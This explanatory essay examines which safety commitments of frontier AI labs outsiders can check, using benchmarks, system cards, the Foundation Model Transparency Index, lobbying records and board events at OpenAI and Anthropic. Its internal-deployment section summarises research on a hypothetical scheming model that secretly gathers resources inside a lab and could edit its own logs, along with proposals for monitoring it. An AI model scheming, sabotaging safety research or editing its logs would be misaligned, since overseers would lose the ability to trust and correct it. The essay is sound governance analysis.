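# Which conditions on safety-motivated AI labs outsiders can verify

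## The conditions, and what it takes to verify one

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) labs build the most capable AI models. Several say that reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason for building it. Critics find this hard to accept. The 2023 essay *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* points out that three of the big labs describe misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and that their leaders admit they do not know how to build a safe version, yet the labs carry on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do roughly anything a person can. Supporters and critics have both proposed conditions that would justify carrying on. Outsiders can check some of these from public evidence, but others concern what happens inside the companies, where few outsiders can look.

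*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best current models on a wide range of capability benchmarks. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models or substantially extends them. A safety-motivated lab is a frontier developer that gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for developing frontier AI. *Stop calling them labs*, a self-described rant on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word "lab" makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless research groups. The complaint is fair, but "lab" remains the usual word, even among people who distrust the companies.

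### Why safety-minded people would run one

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that an organisation that puts safety first has to build its own frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, possibly within a decade, and said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It thought progress on that problem had to come mainly from experiments, which needed large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any method performs as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them will produce evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. Researchers also need to have the model itself, because they cannot study its internal workings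 or retrain it through an ordinary customer interface.

*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* is sympathetic to the argument, but offers a weak guess that models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would teach researchers most of what they want to know about how training shapes behaviour. That research would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and probably not billions. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's essay, Andy Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all face strong pressure to go faster, so a claim that they will resist it needs a long justification. Anthropic conceded that safety research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a balancing act.

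### Eight conditions

A legitimacy condition is a requirement that someone thinks a safety-motivated lab must meet to justify its frontier work. Anthropic proposed several for itself. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a supporter's list in *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), and disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in it. William Saunders wrote *Principles for the AGI Race* after resigning from OpenAI, where he had spent three years on the alignment teams. *Some thoughts* describes a hypothetical lab, and its author declines to grade any real one. Together with a few additions from others, these sources give eight conditions.

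1. Not accelerating the frontier. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and that it had used the first version of Claude for safety research before deploying it. Karnofsky put the general rule more bluntly: the fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers", the better.

2. Stopping when the risks are too high. Saunders wants labs to write down the conditions under which they would leave the race, along with a plan for leaving it. He does not expect them to send everyone home; they could work on making existing models more reliable. *Some thoughts* goes further. Each new employee should hear that the default plan is to pause one day and that their equity might then tank, and the company should plan to ask the government for a global pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds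 conditions for halting deployment among the elements common to the policies of twelve companies.

3. Sharing safety research. Anthropic said it would find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. Karnofsky adds that labs should work with outside safety researchers and not rely on their own teams alone.

4. Supporting regulation. The proposers disagree about what this involves. Karnofsky asked companies to help build a regime of standards and monitoring, but he did not think they should be trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI. *Some thoughts* calls for nearly the opposite, with executives telling policymakers in almost every testimony that superintelligence could destroy the world and that all companies may have to pause.

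5. Strong security. Karnofsky asks for more of it than commercial incentives would produce. If a reckless group can steal a careful lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the lab's care has bought very little.

6. An independent board. In *Some thoughts*, the power to call a pause belongs to people who own no equity in the company, know the risks and can judge the technology. Karnofsky recommends legal forms that free directors from serving shareholders first. Saunders was uneasy that OpenAI's chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy, with an internal safety group that could only advise.

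7. Careful internal use of models. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI models before releasing them, or without ever doing so. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine it, because a model can do harm even if no customer ever touches it. Karnofsky wanted companies to decide early what they would do with systems capable of most human work: put them on safety research, or have them design still more powerful AI.

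8. Honesty about all of these. *Labs should be explicit* asks each lab to state publicly why it builds AGI despite the danger, and which "specific, verifiable observations" would make it strongly consider stopping. *Some thoughts* asks for a reputation for honesty and for keeping commitments, while allowing trade secrets.

These are very different things to check. Anyone can download a safety paper, but if a lab promises to stop, outsiders can inspect only the promise itself until the time comes to keep it.

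### Verified for whom?

Verifying a claim means establishing it from evidence that does not rest on the word of the lab making it. This is slightly stricter than the definition used by Brundage and colleagues, which is confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They propose four levels of audit. At the lower levels, the auditor still relies on a good deal of information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the top, and as of January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible.

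Whether anyone can verify a claim also depends on who is checking it. The public can use the products, read the papers, compare benchmark scores and search official filings. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI rely on this kind of material, which seldom shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They expect non-public information to matter more over time, because developers may keep some dangerous systems in-house and already withhold certain technical details for fear of helping criminals.

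Admitted evaluators are outsiders whom the lab allows to see non-public material. They range from teams with early access to one model to embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. Because their findings come from someone other than the lab, they can in principle verify things on the public's behalf. But they usually get access through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the lab can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Readers who don't know what the evaluators saw can't tell how much their approval covers.

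Insiders (employees, executives and directors) see the most, but they do not all see the same things. Saunders lists having important information withheld as one sign that an employee should consider leaving. Insiders also cannot always share what they know. Saunders says that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company, and that OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public.

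A condition is public if meeting it leaves evidence that anyone can examine, and hidden if only insiders, or outsiders the lab admits, can see whether the lab meets it.

### What makes a condition checkable

Three questions settle most of it:

- Does meeting the condition leave a trace outside the company?
- Does the condition assert that something exists, or that nothing of a certain kind exists?
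- Does it concern past acts or future choices?

Outsiders can see the research a lab publishes, but they have little evidence of whether its security is good, because a lab that has stopped every theft looks the same from outside as one that was robbed without anyone noticing.

It matters as much whether a lab claims that something exists or that it doesn't. A lab can prove that it has published safety research by pointing to one paper, but no single document can prove that it has no dangerous undisclosed model. Someone has to search for such a model and know that the search covered every place it could be. If an incomplete search finds nothing, the claim is more likely to be true but still unproven.

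Unlike past acts, which leave records somewhere, a future choice has none, so outsiders can only examine things that bear on it, such as who holds the power to decide, what that person stands to lose, and whether the lab has described its stopping point in terms others could recognise. Karnofsky thinks promises about such choices should generally be non-binding, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in enough detail. That is probably sensible advice for a company, but it makes checking harder, because a lab can drop a non-binding promise for good or bad reasons and the public sees the same announcement either way. Findings about the present also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them.

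Outsiders can check part of the claim "we do not advance the frontier". When a lab releases a model, anyone can compare its scores with those of rival models available on that date, and a release that beats them all is strong evidence against the claim. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a model that stays on the company's own servers. Anthropic says that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose safety research over public deployment. Outsiders could see that no product had appeared, but they rely largely on Anthropic's account of how good the model was and why it stayed unreleased.

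The claim also means that the lab has no model, released or unreleased, and no published technique that pushed the field forward, which a series of modest releases cannot establish. "Advance" is also partly a claim about cause. A lab that only ships the second-best model may still speed up progress if rivals hurry to stay ahead of it, or if its success draws more money into the industry. To measure this, an outsider would need to know what the rivals would have done had the lab never existed. Matuschak complained that Anthropic did not address in its essay how its actions would affect other labs, and those effects are hard to determine even with full access to the company's files.

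Finally, "do not" describes both a lab's record and its policy. Outsiders can check the record only for released models, and the policy can change with circumstances. Anthropic writes in its essay that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also argues that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. A lab that reasons this way could hold a model back one year, release one near the frontier the next, and still call itself consistent. The public can verify only that, up to a given date, the lab's released models did not lead the field.

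### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Where outsiders cannot verify a condition directly, they tend to ask what the lab's visible conduct suggests about the rest. Suppose there are only two types. A sincere lab would keep its safety commitments even when nobody could see a breach. A strategic lab keeps them only while doing so pays. An observer who starts at 50% for each type then sees the lab do something, and the amount by which this should change the observer's mind depends on one ratio:

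odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere labs that would do it ÷ share of strategic labs that would do it)

Suppose there are 100 sincere labs and 100 strategic ones, and 95 of the sincere labs and 80 of the strategic ones sign a public safety pledge. Since 95 of the 175 signatories are sincere, seeing a lab sign raises an observer's estimate that it is sincere from 50% to 54%. If 60 sincere labs and only 10 strategic ones perform a more demanding act, 60 of those 70 labs are sincere, so seeing a lab perform it raises the estimate from 50% to 86%. These numbers are illustrative.

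| What the observer sees | Sincere labs | Strategic labs | Ratio | Belief in sincerity, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab signs the pledge | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Lab declines to sign | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Lab performs the demanding act | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Lab does not perform it | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

Signing a pledge that almost every lab signs is weak evidence about a lab, but refusing to sign is much stronger evidence. Eleven such pledges would match the single demanding act only if they were independent, which is unlikely when the same wish for a good reputation explains them all. A sceptic who starts with 20% confidence in a lab gets to 23% after the pledge and 60% after the act, so two reasonable people with different starting points can see the same evidence and still disagree.

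People most easily forget the share of strategic labs that would do the same thing. Karnofsky has a habit that helps them remember it. When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, he asks, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" Training a model not to use toxic language fails this test, because customers want that anyway. An act passes if a strategic lab would lose too much by copying it, and the theory of costly signals is about such acts.

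This reasoning applies only to what the observer sees. If a company performs the demanding act internally and the public hears of it only from the company, the observer's only evidence is the announcement. If 60% of strategic labs would make the same announcement, whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 instead of 6 and the observer stays at 50%.

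## What public records show about releases, research and lobbying

Outsiders don't need a lab's permission to track the models it releases, the research it publishes and some of its lobbying. These records are often good, but they usually establish something narrower than the condition people want to check.

### Testing a release against the frontier

Outsiders can fairly test whether a release advanced the public frontier by comparing it with the rival models of its day, provided that testers ran the same benchmarks in the same way on every model and the lead exceeds the margin of error. A claim of general advance requires several kinds of test, because a model can lead at coding and trail at everything else. Outsiders can also compare prices, since a model that matches the leader at a tenth of the price makes that level of ability affordable for many more users. List prices don't show what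 a model costs to run, though, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

Companies often claim the lead themselves. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it said the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI published figures that put its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex well ahead of earlier models from both OpenAI and competitors, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Such a claim would embarrass a lab that had promised to stay behind, but it is also marketing, and the scores behind it are hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 AI companies and found that 12 published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat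 them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will score too high. Outsiders can run their own tests on any model they can pay to use, which gets around the missing code and prompts but doesn't show whether the model saw the test questions in training.

### Late and missing safety reports

A system card, or model card, is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. It proves what the company said on a given date, so critics can hold the company to it later, but it doesn't prove that the tests went as described or that the company included the bad results. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's risk evaluation.

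Outsiders can easily prove that a safety report was late, because they need only the model's release date and the report's publication date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The year before, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit, promising to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the first card to 16 April and notes that it did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the card was six pages long and a longer report appeared in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google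 replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

The three-week gap is a fact, but whether Google broke its promise depends partly on what counts as deployment. Google had labelled the early versions "experimental" and "preview", and the lawmakers asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google's reply did not say when the institute had tested the model. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, which the model card did not disclose.

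Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as thin as Google's, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for that model. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Anyone can check that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks, but that doesn't settle whether a company owes the public a report on a model that isn't its best.

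Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has made some of these promises legally binding. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or materially changed frontier model, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The reports cover capabilities, intended uses, risk assessment results, outside evaluations and safeguards, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A system card can serve as the report, and companies may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025). A company that repeated Google's three-week delay today would risk a fine. It could still publish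 a card that outsiders cannot check, because legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 in response to objections to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The first public dispute under the law came within weeks. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex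 lacked that autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

The Midas Project could build its case entirely from documents that OpenAI had published, which is an improvement over 2025. Outsiders can also read the framework and judge whether it is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought it was not. But outsiders can't check the judgement about autonomy, because OpenAI's own experts made it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

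### What a count of papers can show

A published paper is good evidence that a finding exists and that the lab shared it by a certain date, and other researchers can try to repeat it. A list of a lab's papers also shows roughly what it works on. People often want to infer more than this, especially how seriously the lab takes safety compared with making its models more capable.

The number of safety papers a lab publishes doesn't show what share of its staff works on safety. Suppose two labs each publish 40 in a year, but one has 200 safety researchers among 1,000 technical staff and the other has 50 among 2,500. The first devotes 20% of its technical staff to safety and the second 2%. Author lists help a little, because the number of different names on the papers sets a minimum for how many people did any safety work. But they don't show how much time each person spent on it, and some co-authors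 may work at universities. The share of computing power spent on safety is even harder to estimate, since a paper may describe an experiment in detail without indicating what share of the lab's chips it used.

The ratio of safety papers to capability papers depends on what a lab chooses to publish. A lab that keeps most of its capability research private, as Anthropic said it did, will have a high ratio however it spends its money. That policy may well be a good one, but it means outsiders can't use the ratio to judge how the lab divides its spending between safety and capabilities.

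A count of published papers also doesn't show what a lab found and withheld. A lab may withhold a result because it would help criminals or because it would embarrass the company, and outsiders see no paper in either case. They don't know how the lab decides what to publish, so they can't use the published papers to estimate how many are missing.

A few companies disclose how their teams are organised or how they divide computing power. Wan and colleagues looked for an organisation chart of the teams behind each company's main model and found one only at AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer stated how they divide computing power among their teams. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about computing, so neither disclosed its split.

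### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build products on. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition in December 2025. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use and effects. A company gets one point for each indicator it discloses in enough detail.

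Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could point to further disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

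| Company | Score out of 100 | Who compiled the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers |
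| xAI | 14 | Researchers |

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the drop came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024. But the researchers also revised the indicators, keeping only nine unchanged, adding 55 new ones and making several of the others stricter. The four companies that joined the index in 2025 also all scored below average. Comparisons between companies in the same year are more reliable. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and more, except for a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting user data.

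In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% previously. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Anthropic might have gained a few points by taking part.

The index rewards only disclosure, whereas safety scorecards grade labs on their practices. Eight companies got the point for describing how they protect their model weights from theft. That is more than researchers had found a year earlier, when 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House better security had published nothing about it. But the point is very little evidence that the protection works. IBM's score of 95 likewise reflects its openness about its models, which are not frontier models, and it would have got the same score for being open about poor practices.

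### What lobbying filings contain

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports. Each report names the client and its lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted, and the issues they raised, with bill numbers where practicable. It also gives lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000. Filers do not have to say whether the client supported or opposed a bill, which members of Congress the lobbyists met, or what wording they proposed.

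OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold, from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but these totals don't show whether it lobbied for stricter or weaker rules. The Lobbying Disclosure Act also doesn't cover lobbying of state legislatures, which have written much of America's AI law. And it counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying over three months, so a chief executive who meets a few senators a year need not be named.

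The European Union's transparency register similarly lists roughly how much an organisation spends on lobbying, which laws it tracks and how many people work on them. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, also publishes lists of meetings between lobbyists and its senior officials. To learn what a lobbyist asked for, an outsider needs the letters or other documents sent to officials. Companies sometimes publish these. Otherwise, the outsider has to request them from the government, and in the United States the federal freedom of information law covers agencies but not Congress.

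### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's position on the EU AI Act became public through a records request. In the spring of 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals and called for global AI regulation. Time then published documents it had obtained from the European Commission, including a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials nine months earlier (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

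The argument was over the label "high risk", which brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission's record of a meeting in June 2022 notes that three OpenAI staff worried that general-purpose systems would get the label by default. In the September paper OpenAI made specific requests:

- Officials should drop an amendment that put systems in the high-risk class if their text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought that the Act's rules on labelling AI content were enough.
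- General-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high risk in themselves, though some uses of them might.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should escape the high-risk class.

The European Parliament approved its version of the Act in June 2023. This version left out the amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It instead gave makers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, an approach that OpenAI told Time it had supported. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for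 its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

These papers prove what OpenAI requested in writing, and that most of it was adopted. They don't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser duties on general-purpose AI. The charge of hypocrisy is also a little harder to support than the headline suggests, since a company can consistently want a licence for the most powerful future systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. However, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, fairly complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted legislators' proposals to make such measures a legal minimum. Without the papers, outsiders would have known only that OpenAI took an interest in the Act.

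### Anthropic and SB 1047

Anthropic stated its position on SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, in public letters. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans that met certain standards, and would have let the state sue them before any disaster happened. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if it were amended. It argued that safety practice was too young for the state to prescribe, and asked legislators to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It also opposed the new state agency that the bill would have created.

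Legislators removed the agency, narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred, and made other changes that Anthropic had requested. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that month, preferring federal rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

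People still disagree about how to interpret Anthropic's letters on the bill. Supporters can point out that Anthropic told the governor the bill was probably worth having while OpenAI was fighting it. Critics can reply that Anthropic got most of what it wanted, weakened the bill and never formally endorsed it. The letters are consistent with both accounts. Some critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to kill the bill in private. The letters can't confirm or rule this out, because they contain only what Anthropic was willing to publish.

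Outsiders also learn little from a lab's support for a law unless they know what the law requires. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had removed the independent audits. The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic supported disclosure rules, but it is no evidence that it would have supported audits. Whether supporting a law requires enough sacrifice to reveal a lab's motives is a separate question.

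### Election money

Unlike lobbying reports, election filings show which side the money supported. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors and list the candidates it spends money to help or defeat.

The biggest AI super PAC is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigns for a single, light set of national rules. The first candidate it set out to defeat in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

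Brockman gave his own money, so the filings show what OpenAI's president wants from Congress but not whether OpenAI wants the same. Anthropic's gift came from the company, and the public knows of it because Anthropic chose to announce it. The recipient, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. If another lab gave to a similar group without announcing it, outsiders might never find out.

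Each condition therefore has some public record behind it, with a limit that more careful reading won't remove:

| Condition | Public record | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accelerating the frontier | Release dates, independent benchmark scores, prices | Whether a released model beat its public rivals on those tests | How good unreleased models are; whether rivals sped up in response |
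| Honesty about safety | System cards and safety frameworks | What the company claimed and when; whether a report was late or missing | That the tests went as described; that the company left nothing out |
| Honesty about safety | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Which of 100 items a company disclosed | That the disclosed practices are good, or work |
| Sharing safety research | Published papers | That a finding exists and others can test it | What the lab withheld; its share of staff or computing for safety |
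| Supporting regulation | US lobbying reports | Who paid, roughly how much, and on which bills | The position taken and the wording requested |
| Supporting regulation | EU register and meeting lists | Which laws a company follows, its approximate spending, some of its meetings | What it asked for |
| Supporting regulation | Public letters and documents released on request | The exact requests on a given date | What the company asked for in private; whether it caused a change in the law |
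| Supporting regulation | Election-spending reports | Donors to super PACs; candidates helped or opposed | The donor's motives; who funds nonprofits that keep donors secret |

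## What stays inside the labs

Public records cover what a lab releases, publishes or files. Much of the conduct that the eight conditions concern happens before anything is made public or filed, or is never recorded publicly. For example, staff may use a new model internally before its release, a board may argue about delaying a launch, or a security team may miss an intruder. Since 2025, new laws and Anthropic's stock-market listing have exposed some of this conduct, though often only to officials.

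### Models at work before release

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, a lab's use of its own models. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They expect the most advanced models to be used inside the companies first, and some never to be released. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to a lab if it does research than if it is sold as a product. A lab that uses a model this way builds its next one sooner and pulls further ahead. It also has a reason to release less, because releases help rivals catch up.

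Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. A lab might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. With access to the lab's code and computers, such a model could gather resources without anyone noticing. Alternatively, a few people inside a company could gain enormous power before the public or the government knew the technology existed. Both outcomes are hypothetical, and in April 2025 the researchers knew of no public evidence of how carefully companies vetted the models they used internally.

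METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why a safety test just before launch comes too late. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful model can cause harm before it is released. Employees can misuse it in secret, it can misbehave during training, and thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Switching off a product doesn't undo the training run, so even an unused model is a risk if its server is badly guarded.

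Outsiders can't see internal deployment because it has no customers, price list or launch date. Testing a model's public version isn't enough, since staff may use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. METR gives the example of image generators, which will produce photorealistic pictures of almost anything until a company adds its restrictions.

### What a lab would have to log

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* says that, at a minimum, a company should log all internal use of its frontier models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything worrying. After reviewing public materials, its author suspected that companies leave most internal use unmonitored. The essay also describes a stronger system that would step in while the model is still working, which will probably be necessary soon.

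For an outsider to check a lab's conduct months later, the records would have to include at least:

- which version of the model ran, when, and which safeguards were off;
- which employee or AI agent started the task, and what code, data and systems the model could reach;
- what the model did, including the commands it ran and the files it changed;
- which alerts the monitoring raised, who looked at them and what they decided;
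- the dates of tests for dangerous capabilities, alongside the date when staff in general got access.

The dates would show whether a lab had followed METR's advice to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

A log that the lab can edit doesn't prove much. The model may be able to edit it too, because labs already use their models to write security-critical code. A lab could make later edits detectable by giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The fingerprint can't show that the log was complete, but an evaluator could check that by comparing the log with the lab's use of computing power. If the chips set aside for internal work ran for a million hours in a month and the log accounts for 700,000, the lab has 300,000 hours to explain. The public wouldn't need to read these records, but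 the lab has to start keeping them before anyone asks for them.

### Capabilities that no outsider has measured

Public benchmarks lag behind the models a lab has internally, because outsiders can only test a model after its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months every public comparison left out the company's best model. The gap differs from model to model, and some models are never released, so outsiders can't correct for it by adding seven months of progress to the best public results. Evaluators given access by a lab can get a more current picture. METR, for example, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

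Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with what executives and staff say. Stix and colleagues collected several such remarks, including Google's 2024 statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code and a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the figure would reach 90% within three to six months. Such figures don't show which model wrote the code, how hard the work was or whether anybody checked it. Executives also have an incentive to overstate them to impress investors.

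Electricity use is harder to fake. A data centre that draws 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. That limits how much training it can do in a month. But the same chips can also answer customers' questions, and the meter reading is the same either way. Spending figures are also limited as evidence. Anthropic has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These totals show how much computing the company expects to need, but not how good its unreleased models are.

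Outsiders often have to wait to find out whether even a precise leak is true. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Reuters saw a copy of Anthropic's draft prospectus in September 2026 and reported that a single share would give the founders 50.1% of the votes on key matters. Anyone could confirm this when the prospectus came out four weeks later. Outsiders may never be able to check a leak about an unreleased model.

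Labs have a good reason for some of this secrecy. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it a little protection from thieves, and a detailed public account of a lab's defences would help anyone planning to break in. So when a lab says little about its security, outsiders can't tell whether that security is weak. As a compromise, METR proposes that labs publish their policies for deciding whether to build larger models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and limiting the risks of internal use. It also wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders can't otherwise know whether a lab follows its policies.

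### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Outsiders already knew the board could do this, because OpenAI had disclosed that its nonprofit board controlled the company and owed nothing to investors. Within days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Five days after the dismissal Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

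OpenAI's published structure accurately showed who held formal power, but outsiders couldn't use it to estimate whether that power would survive a staff revolt. People still disagree about that. In the comments on AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one reader called the board effectively powerless. Another replied that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50% that week, so the dismissal might have held. A third answered that the odds might only reflect what traders didn't know, such as how strong the relationship with Microsoft was. If so, the board could have been certain to lose without outsiders being able to tell.

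The board's reasons stayed hidden too. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, but in March 2024 it published only a summary of the findings, which attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust and not to a dispute about safety or the pace of development. Outsiders therefore depend on that summary, and on what former directors choose to say, to judge whether the board acted over safety.

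### Anthropic's Trust before the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and the Trust holds a special class of shares. Anthropic disclosed that a "supermajority" of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but did not disclose how large that supermajority must be.

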